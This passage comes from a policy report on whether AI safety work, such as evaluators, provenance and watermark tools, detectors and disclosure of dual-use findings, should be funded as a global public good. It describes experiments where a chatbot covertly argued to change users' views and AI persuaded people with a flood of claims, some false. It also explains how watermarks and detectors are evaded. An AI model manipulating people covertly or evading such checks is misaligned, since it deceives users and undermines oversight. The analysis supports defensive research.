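But relying on one national institute would be risky, as the American centre's silence shows. National institutes also pursue their own countries' aims, so other governments would have reason to want a second opinion. Gates and Szakal list the global adoption of American AI among the aims of the centre's proposed budget increase, and NIST (2026) wrote that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network.

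A second evaluator can also catch the first one's mistakes. The private company Irregular found a similar jump in ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on "hard" problems rose from 17% to 39%, though neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Irregular used different tasks from AISI's, so the setup error in AISI's range cannot explain this result.

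Governments are unlikely to hand all of this work to an international body. AISI has argued that state evaluators can use national-security expertise that others lack, and states will not share all of it. Thurnherr (2025) concluded in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Curl expected countries to resist giving up authority over AI and thought extra funding would do little to change that.

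Some evaluation has to be local. A test in London may show whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but not whether a health service in Kenya can rely on it to answer patients in Swahili. Testing the model for that use would mostly benefit people in Kenya, so it is closer to a national public good. An international funder might still pay for it as development aid, but the free-riding argument for doing so is weak.

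The strongest candidate for shared international funding is therefore a small number of well-secured evaluators that test for cross-border dangers. Two would be enough to check each other, and a third would preserve that check if one stopped publishing. Countries that contribute should get a written right to the results, including any too sensitive to publish, because an institute that publishes its findings today may stop under its next government.

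## Testing whether information-integrity tools are a public good

A proposal to fund information-integrity tools may cover signed records of where a file came from, watermarks hidden in generated content, detectors that analyze content afterwards, or software that helps platforms moderate users' posts. The official has to test each type separately, because they fail for different reasons.

### Provenance records

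The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. It publishes an open technical specification, as IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news media, explains. The records go by the name Content Credentials and work in four steps:

1. A camera or an AI system creates a file and attaches a record of how it did so. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* lists what such a record may contain, including the AI system and model, the time, and whether AI generated the content or edited it.
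2. The software computes a short code from the file's contents and signs the code and the record with a secret key. If someone later alters the file, the signature no longer matches.
3. An editing program that supports the standard adds a signed entry of its own.
4. A platform checks the signatures and shows viewers the result.

The specification is a public good, since anyone can read and use it. But recognition of a signature is excludable, because software that checks the records accepts only signatures from approved issuers. Whoever keeps the list of issuers can therefore exclude a signer.

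In Barrett's scheme the standard is a coordination good, worth little until cameras, editing software and platforms all support it. If half of all cameras wrote a record, half of editing programs preserved it and half of platforms displayed it, all independently, only one edited photo in eight would reach viewers with its record intact. If no platform displayed the records, viewers would not benefit from more cameras writing them.

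Adoption is uneven. Leica and Nikon began adding support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attached a record only to images with AI edits, so other photos carried no evidence that they were free of such edits. By July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* had found records on 15 of the 6,845 images in its sample, or 0.22%.

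Platforms are the weakest part of the chain. When The Washington Post uploaded a fake video to several of them in 2025, none kept its Content Credentials, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. Many platforms use the credentials to apply their own label and then strip the credentials from the file, according to Make Influence, a marketing site. Viewers may therefore see a label they cannot check.

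People often see no label on AI-generated content. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images.

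Some of these failures occur because companies use different signals. IPTC noted that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta had marked these images with a standard metadata field, which the other platforms evidently did not act on. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models.

But coordination cannot be the whole problem. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms that stripped or ignored the records, sit on C2PA's steering committee, and TikTok joined them in July 2026 (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). A coordination good should more or less enforce itself once enough parties take part. This one hasn't, probably because a platform gains little from telling users that a popular video is fake. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI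 content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Instagram put more of the responsibility for labelling on the people who post.

A valid signed record can also mislead. The C2PA specification lets software omit the entry that discloses AI generation, so a person can pass a generated image through ordinary editing tools and get a properly signed file with no mention of AI.

### Watermarks

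A developer builds a watermark into the content as the model generates it. For text, a secret key makes the model slightly favour certain words when several would do, and anyone with the key can check whether those words appear more often than they would by chance. For images, the generator adds a pattern too faint to see. A watermark can survive when a platform strips metadata, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* acknowledges is still common, and it can point to a stored copy of the lost metadata.

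A watermarking method is non-rival, and a developer can publish it. The ability to check for the mark is harder to share, because a forger with the key could edit an image until the mark disappeared, or add the mark to a genuine photo to discredit it. If the developer keeps the key secret and lets only chosen partners check content, the checking service is a club good.

Watermarking is close to a weakest-link good. If 19 of 20 popular generators mark their output, someone planning to deceive will use the twentieth, or download a model and switch the watermark off. The other 19 watermarks still help somewhat, because many people who spread fakes don't try to avoid them. But they can make matters worse if viewers come to assume that unmarked content is genuine.

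A legal requirement might bring in the twentieth developer, but more money would not. Masnick reported in August 2026 that EU transparency rules had led Anthropic to watermark the text its models write. He objected that a label reading "some AI was used" does not distinguish a non-native speaker who wanted help with grammar from a fraudster.

Masnick also passed on a warning from WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports AI transparency rules. In its scenario, a documentary filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs editing software that supports C2PA. She later sends reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, and the file could reveal who she is, even though she never used AI. A funder should therefore ask what personal data a provenance tool records by default, particularly if people will use it under repressive governments.

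### Detectors

A detector works without the cooperation of whoever made the content. Its developer trains a classifier on examples of real and generated material, and the classifier scores new material by how likely it is to be generated. Because the classifier relies on traces left by past generators, a new generator can make it less reliable until the developer retrains it.

Recent tests are discouraging. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors for 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. In June it had reported that Pangram, which detects AI-written text, often misclassified a chatbot's writing when it rhymed. These tests show that a determined person can beat the detectors, but they do not measure how often the detectors are wrong about ordinary content or how far accuracy drops when a new generator comes out.

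Even a fairly accurate detector misleads when fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of the photos sent to a newsroom are fake, and the detector flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of the real ones. Out of 10,000 photos it would flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine pictures, so only about 15% of its warnings would be right. In general, if a share *f* of the content is fake and the detector flags a share *t* of the fakes and a share *e* of the real items, then

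$$\text{share of warnings that are right} = \frac{tf}{tf + e(1-f)}$$

An open detector, like published test questions, is closer to a common-pool resource than to a public good, because a forger who can query it freely can revise a fake until it passes. A detector that only selected newsrooms and fact-checkers can use is a club good. Other safety tools raise the same problem of keeping knowledge from adversaries. Someone also has to pay to retrain detectors as new generators appear, so a tool funded by a one-off grant would soon be outdated.

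### Shared moderation software

ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, is a non-profit that maintains free moderation software for platforms. Its two main tools are Osprey and Coop. A platform feeds Osprey a stream of events, such as new posts and accounts, and the platform's staff write rules for what to flag or block. Cases that need judgement can go to Coop, where a moderator decides what to do. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey.

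This software passes both tests for a public good. It also avoids the weakness of detectors, because a platform can run the public code while keeping its own rules secret. In Barrett's terms, the code is a single best effort, since one good version can serve every platform, although that version needs upkeep. Small platforms gain the most because they could not afford to build such systems themselves, but they still have to pay moderators.

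However, the software is only partly an information-integrity tool. Much of its use is against spam, scams and child abuse material, and moderators cannot use it to determine whether a video is genuine. Anyone seeking "integrity" money to build it should specify which of these problems it would reduce.

### Undisclosed AI in campaign advertising

These tools had an obvious use in the 2026 US midterms. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than $137 million had been spent on them, whereas the project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. More than 70% of the videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

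Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage of a handshake, but an advertisement for the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton showed his opponent, James Talarico, delivering a monologue about God and gender that he never gave. Viewers would have learned from a prominent label that the speech was not a recording. But television viewers cannot inspect a file's metadata, and a campaign that wants to hide its use of AI can remove the metadata before releasing the advertisement.

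The campaigns already knew which videos they had made with AI, but they had no obligation to say so. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blamed this on a patchwork of state laws. A uniform disclosure rule would address the problem more directly than an international fund, and most of the benefit would go to American voters. Even full disclosure has limits. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters who recognise an advertisement as AI may still absorb its false claims.

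### Persuasion by conversation

Provenance labels are even less useful against AI that changes minds by arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

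Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell when a partner was telling them falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Even a perfect provenance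 tool would therefore have left most of their persuasive effect in place.

It is less clear how much harm such persuasion does outside experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment closer to everyday use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

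Exposure probably explains the difference, because people seldom choose to spend 15 minutes being argued with about policy. That could change, since CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes midterm campaigns experimenting with AI text conversations, sometimes to persuade. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that persuasion on the scale of the experiments has yet to appear outside them.

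Users of the covert chatbot knew that they were talking to a machine, but they did not know that someone had instructed it to change their minds, and neither a signature nor a watermark would have revealed this. An official worried about this harm should look at rules for the companies that deploy chatbots, or at research on detecting hidden instructions.

### Who pays now

Industry pays for most of the shared work. ROOST launched in Paris in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*. C2PA is an industry coalition, and camera makers and platforms each decide how much to spend supporting its standard.

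These companies have reasons to share the cost of moderation software, which all of them need and few compete on. They have much less reason to pay outsiders to reveal how often their own labels fail. Regular public audits like Indicator's are therefore a better candidate for outside money than another version of the standard. The published results are a public good, and the tests cost much less than building the tools.

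### The political objection

People disagree about what "integrity" means, so voters may see a publicly funded tool as partisan. In the midterms, Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81% of the AI-made advertisements that the Wesleyan Media Project found and 88% of the spending on them. A tool that flagged every such advertisement under the same rule would still have flagged mostly Republican ones.

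Defenders can reply that provenance tools show where content came from, not whether it is true. A genuine photo can carry a false caption, and an AI-made chart can be accurate. This is a good answer for signed records and watermarks, as long as the label gives a plain fact such as "made with AI" and the same rule applies to everyone. It is weaker for detectors, whose mistakes may hurt one side more than the other, and it does not work for moderation, because someone has to decide which posts to remove.

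ROOST keeps some distance from those decisions because it supplies software but does not run a platform or moderate content. A public funder could do the same by paying for open code, an open standard and published audits, and leaving the choice of rules to platforms and courts. The funder would then not have to judge whose speech is honest, but this would not satisfy critics who think any AI label casts suspicion on lawful speech.

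## Screening for dual use: what should not be shared with everyone

A deepfake detector that anyone can query helps forgers improve their fakes. Much other safety work is dual use, meaning it can both protect and harm. A funder should therefore not give some outputs to everyone, even if they pass both tests for a public good. Some safety research makes AI systems more capable, some protective knowledge helps attackers, and some safeguards lead people to take more risks. The official should check for all three problems before making publication a condition of a grant.

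### Safety work that raises capability

Blomquist and colleagues use the term "safety-capability paradox" for the difficulty of making AI safer without also making it more capable. One of their examples is interpretability, since a better view of a model's inner workings helps overseers notice problems but may also help engineers build more powerful and riskier systems. Some safety measures also require very capable AI. The table shows which kinds of safety work they think can and cannot be separated from capability research.

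| Separable | Entangled |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful content or discrimination | Alignment research that needs an advanced understanding of AI |
| Protocols for testing safety properties | Evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Incident response plans and documentation standards | Reliability improvements that also raise performance |
| Tools for auditing and explaining AI behaviour | Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check) |
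| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | |

These lists are only a rough guide. Evaluation appears in both columns, and tools for explaining AI behaviour are listed as separable even though interpretability is an example of the paradox. The official therefore has to look at what each project would produce.

When safety research also makes models more capable, companies have a commercial reason to pay for it, as they did with RLHF, so a grant may add little. Governments may also refuse to share such research if they worry more about a competitor's AI than about accidents.

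### What safety benchmarks measure

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether progress on safety benchmarks is distinct from progress in general. Their main analysis worked like this:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation.
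3. They used it to give each model a capabilities score. If *B* is the table of scaled scores, with one row per model, and *PC*₁ is the list of weights, then model *i* has the score

$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

4. They compared how the capabilities score and each safety benchmark ranked the models. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

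| What a high safety score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| It gives the kind of answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| It resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
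| It does not just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, score higher on many safety benchmarks and advertise the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They think grant applications also encourage it, because funders who want to pay for safety give researchers a reason to describe capability work as safety work.

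The study shows that more capable models do better on many safety tests, which suggests that those scores will improve without a grant. Negative correlations suggest problems that get worse as models improve, where outside money is more likely to make a difference. The study does not show that safety research makes models more capable.

Results like these depend heavily on the metric. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, one common measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and another had only 20.1%.

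*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the same sensitivity in benchmarks for AI agents. R-Judge asks a model to tell unsafe records of agent behaviour from harmless ones. Models' scores on it had a 71% correlation with their scores on a general knowledge test when the metric gave equal weight to both kinds of record, and 16% when it counted only the harmless ones. Under R-Judge's headline metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. The researchers also saw a strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks in an initial sample of seven models, but it disappeared when they looked at 18.

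Other work casts doubt on benchmark labels. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Rankings on BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result companies report when they release a model, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 10% between models' general quality, as judged by users, and their safety scores.

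There is no single answer to whether safety scores measure capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of safety benchmarks report how closely scores on them correlate with capability. A funder can require this of applicants and ask which models and metric they used.

### Knowledge that helps attackers

Dangerous knowledge should not be shared with everyone, even though the wider definition of a global public good calls for universal access. If a laboratory publishes a way to defeat a safeguard, any number of criminals can use it, and nobody can take it back. The same properties that make a vaccine formula valuable would then make the publication a public bad, a harm that spreads as freely as a public good's benefits. Agricultural researchers can share seed openly because few people could do harm with better wheat, but laboratories that share pathogens have to be more careful.

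Sharing most protective knowledge has both benefits and risks. Publishing a software flaw, for example, helps attackers as well as defenders, and the outcome depends largely on which of them can act first.

### The PHP flaws

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of them to a 2024 audit, for which the foundation had obtained money from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. While fixing another problem, a developer noticed that if PHP ran out of memory at exactly the wrong moment, it could leave half-finished data and later treat it as valid. Nobody knew how to exploit this. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the security team, which decided by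 consensus, could not agree on one.

On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began a new audit through Patch the Planet. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that this OpenAI programme gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. Twelve days later Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day.

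The developers then kept the flaw secret for ten weeks while they prepared a fix. PHP's developers publish only source code, which other organisations package for users, so those organisations received the patch early. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to protect sites whose owners were slow to update. Volker Dusch, who worked on the response, described these steps in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, an interview with Barnes (2026).

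The flaws leaked one day before the patches were due, Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. A software distributor, Chainguard, then published patched versions more than six hours early. This was risky because, as Dusch pointed out, people can now turn a patch into an attack much faster than before. Someone may have known about the flaws before the leak, since Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

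Even so, Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. In November the developers patched seven more critical vulnerabilities, including one left over from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

The patch became a global public good on 21 October, when anyone could download it for free. Each site was protected only once its owner installed the patch or a firewall blocked the attack. The firewall rules were a club good, because they protected only the firewall companies' customers. A full description of the flaw would have been a public bad in August, when no site had a defence. It became more useful than harmful as owners updated, because other developers could use it to look for similar mistakes in their own software.

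Waiting has a cost too, since attackers may find the flaw themselves. If the chance of this is *p* each week, the chance that it happens within *w* weeks is

$$1 - (1-p)^w$$

If the chance of someone else finding a fault is 2% a week, the chance over ten weeks of secrecy is 18%. That risk is probably worth accepting if immediate publication would expose every site. At 20% a week, the ten-week risk is 89%, and it would be better to release a partial fix early. Calif and OpenAI found the same fault on the same day, which suggests that the weekly chance was not small for anyone with similar tools.

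The case also suggests that funding developers to fix flaws would shorten the time those flaws have to stay secret. The foundation blames the earlier delay on the security team's lack of resources and how it made decisions. AI has since made it much easier to send in reports. Between July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. A grant that pays only for finding flaws would add to that workload.

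### Anthropic's lattice results

Cryptographers designed lattice cryptography to withstand attacks by quantum computers. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on results found by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. As the problems get larger, its running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

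Outside experts assessed the results before Anthropic published them. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack does not break the two main US lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers.

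Until 30 November the results were a club good, available to Anthropic and its reviewers. Publication made them, including the attack, a global public good. Cryptographers everywhere can now check which systems the attack threatens, while using it would require a powerful quantum computer.

Unlike the delay in the PHP case, this one was meant to give reviewers time to establish how serious the attack was. Replacing encryption across the world takes years, so no patch could have removed the danger within weeks. But the public received the discovery together with an informed judgement of it, without which some organisations might have abandoned the new standards and gone back to older encryption that is more vulnerable to quantum computers.

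The choice would have been harder if the attack had broken a widely used standard. That same week, US officials urged a faster switch to new encryption because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography in current use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). They told the public what to do without explaining how the attacks work. That warning is a public good, even though the discoveries behind it remain secret.

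### When safer systems lead to riskier use

People may respond to a safeguard by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975, Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously. Later findings have been more encouraging. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat-belt laws saved lives and found no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless.

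The effect could be larger for AI, since a safeguard can change how much people use a system as well as how carefully they use it. Doubts about reliability and security are a major reason why businesses hold back from using AI agents. Suppose a monitoring tool prevents a share *s* of the harm that agents do to outsiders, and companies respond by increasing their use of agents by a share *g*. The remaining harm, as a fraction of the original, is

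$$(1-s)(1+g)$$

The benefit to outsiders disappears when *g* reaches *s*/(1 − *s*). Doubling the use of agents cancels the benefit if the tool prevents half of the harm, and a fivefold increase cancels it if the tool prevents 80%. Less growth is enough to cancel it if companies also give agents riskier jobs, such as making payments without approval.

Wider use benefits users, but it creates a negative externality when the added risk falls on people who had no say. It is hard to tell how much safeguards increase AI use, since use is growing quickly for other reasons. A funder can still reduce the effect by requiring a safeguard's developers to publish how often it fails. A company that knows a monitor misses one harmful action in five is less likely to let its AI agents work unsupervised.

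### What rivals could work on together

Governments may hesitate to share safety work with a rival even when criminals could do little with the work. The danger depends largely on what each side would learn, so Bucknall and colleagues favoured verification and shared protocols.

Verification can be limited to checking a claim that both sides already know, such as how much computing power went into training a model. The Open Skies Treaty set a similar limit by letting countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors at a data centre might still learn about its security. Developers can make hidden backdoors easier to catch by working in the open and paying outsiders who find faults. Protocols mostly contain what the parties already know, though countries may try to shape them to suit their own companies.

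Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster can serve almost any purpose. Evaluations can reveal how to get more out of a model. For example, researchers found that models did better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and developers later put that instruction into some models. A precise test of a dangerous ability can also help someone trying to develop that ability measure their progress. These problems don't affect every project in the two areas. Tests for bias and testing software such as Inspect reveal little sensitive information.

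These judgements rest on reasoning about risks, not on experiments, and they concern rival states rather than the general public. It can be right to share a finding with a rival but not with the public. For example, two governments that both fear terrorists might share a warning about biological weapons that neither would publish.

Export controls can complicate such arrangements. In October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Until a final list takes effect, exporters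 must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption makes economic sense, because a government cannot exclude anyone from information that is already public. But it could make a finding easier to share with everybody than with one vetted foreign laboratory. For dual-use research, sharing with the vetted laboratory should be easier. Anyone setting up a research group with Chinese members should therefore find out early whether its private exchanges would need a licence.

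### Choosing how to release an output

The official can work through these questions with the applicant before signing a grant agreement, and again when the results are in:

1. Can the output be divided? A warning, a method and a dataset may need different treatment, so the remaining questions apply to each part separately.
2. What could a hostile user do with it that they cannot do already? If the answer is very little, release it openly.
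3. If it would help a hostile user, can defenders remove the danger within a reasonable time? If they can, give it to those who will make the fix and set a date for releasing it to everyone.
4. If they cannot, does anyone outside the project need it to protect people? If so, share it within a vetted group that has written rules and good security.
5. If nobody outside needs it, do not release it. Publish a summary of the findings if the summary is safe.

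If other researchers are likely to make the same discovery soon, a long delay in publishing achieves little. If the output would mainly make models more capable, the official should first ask whether public money should pay for it. In doubtful cases, it is better to start with the smaller audience, because a funder can widen access later but cannot withdraw a publication.

Here is how the procedure would treat four outputs:

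| Output | Decision | Reason | Signs of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard form for reporting AI incidents | Open release | Attackers gain almost nothing, and the form is more useful when more organisations adopt it | If withheld, countries collect records that nobody can compare |
| A prompt that defeats several developers' safeguards | Delayed release | Developers can block it if they hear about it first | If released too early, people use it before developers respond; if too late, others find it while developers do nothing |
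| Questions that test whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus | Vetted group | Evaluators need the questions, but no patch protects people from a virus | If the group is too large, the questions turn up online; if it is too small, governments outside it allow models they would have restricted |
| The weights of a model trained to carry out cyberattacks | No release | Nobody can recall the weights, and defenders mainly need the results | If released, attackers use copies of the model; if the results are secret too, nobody can check claims about it |

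Withholding a model's weights need not deprive defenders of its abilities. The developer can let them use the model under supervision, much as OpenAI gave open-source projects access to its restricted models. Blomquist and colleagues similarly suggest that trusted intermediaries could help spread safety methods without revealing sensitive details.

Reviewers who want to avoid blame will tend to withhold too much, because the harm from wrongly sharing a finding is much easier to see than the harm from wrongly withholding it. A leak or an attack makes the news, but nobody hears about the defence that a researcher abroad would have built from a finding that stayed secret.

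### Screening as an excuse for secrecy

Critics can fairly object that this kind of screening is easy to abuse. A company could call an embarrassing test result dangerous, and a government could withhold a safety method to keep an advantage over its rivals. Secrecy can also make it easier to leave problems unfixed. PHP's developers saw the first signs of a serious flaw in 2024 and had still not fixed it when outsiders showed in 2026 how to exploit it. A publication deadline would have given them a stronger reason to settle on a fix.

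Grant agreements can make this screening harder to abuse. Openness should be the default, and anyone who wants to withhold an output should have to say what harm it would enable and who would be likely to cause it. Citing "security reasons" would not be enough. Every restriction should expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless a reviewer renews it in writing. The reviewer should not work for the developer or for the government that benefits from the secrecy. The funder should also publish a list of what it has withheld, with a general description of each item and the date of its next review.

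Even with these rules, reviewers with enough expertise often have ties to the industry, and countries outside a vetted group have to trust people they did not choose. A funder can reduce those countries' distrust by including reviewers from countries that do not build leading AI systems. If nearly all of a project's useful results would have to stay within a few governments, those governments are its natural funders.

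## Measuring how much is missing

By Samuelson's condition, the world spends too little on AI safety if one more dollar would bring more than a dollar of combined benefit to everyone. Checking this requires estimating current spending, which can only be done roughly, and what more spending would achieve, which is mostly guesswork.

### What donors give

A few foundations supply most of the publicly visible funding, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives far more than the rest. The figures below are best guesses as of August 2026, based on public grant lists, announcements and a job advertisement.

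| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | About $25 million | About $55 million |
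| Total | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion |

The forecasts are less certain than the 2025 figures. Longview's forecast doubles what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give $1 billion to all causes in 2026, and the $250 million is a guess at the part that will go to AI safety. The figures may also count some money twice, because Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, which makes grants of its own. On the other hand, Coefficient's 2025 figure covers only its public grants.

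Much of the total comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that just over $200 million of that came from other donors.

The table leaves out governments, some of which pay for their own evaluators, and AI companies, whose share could be large. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. If a company spent $10 billion a year on research computing, 6% would be $600 million, more than all the donors in the table gave in 2025.

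An older figure, about $100 million for 2024, is out of date. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) used it in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* to argue that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The lower multiple assumes spending of $290 billion a year, about 1% of US GDP. That is about 160 times the donations expected in 2026. The gap is still enormous, but the multiple shrinks too much in two years to be a good basis for a budget.

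### Jones's estimate of what is worth spending

The $290 billion comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Jones (2025). He starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

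Jones assumes that advanced AI carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Avoiding that risk is worth

$$1\% \times \$10{,}000{,}000 = \$100{,}000 \text{ per person}$$

which is more than a year of US GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

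The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk with certainty. Real spending would remove only some of it, so Jones adds two assumptions about effectiveness. Let *δ*₀ be the risk with no spending, *φ* the share of it that money could ever remove, and *ξ* the fraction of that removable share that one year's entire GDP would eliminate. After spending equal to *X* years of GDP, the remaining risk is

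$$\delta(X) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,(1-\xi)^X$$

In the baseline case, *δ*₀ is 1%, and *φ* and *ξ* are both one half. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. Jones assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and gives no weight to people who are not yet born. He then finds the yearly spending at which the last dollar spent on reducing the risk is worth as much as a dollar of ordinary consumption.

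| Assumption | Baseline | With a lower value | With a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0.5%: spend 8.3% of GDP | 2%: spend 23.2% |
| Share that money can remove | 50% | 20%: spend 5.9% | 80%: spend 20.8% |
| Part of that share removed by a year's GDP | 50% | 20%: spend 7.2% | 80%: spend 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million: spend 8.3% | $15 million: spend 20.2% |
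| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5: spend 16.9% | 20: spend 10.2% |
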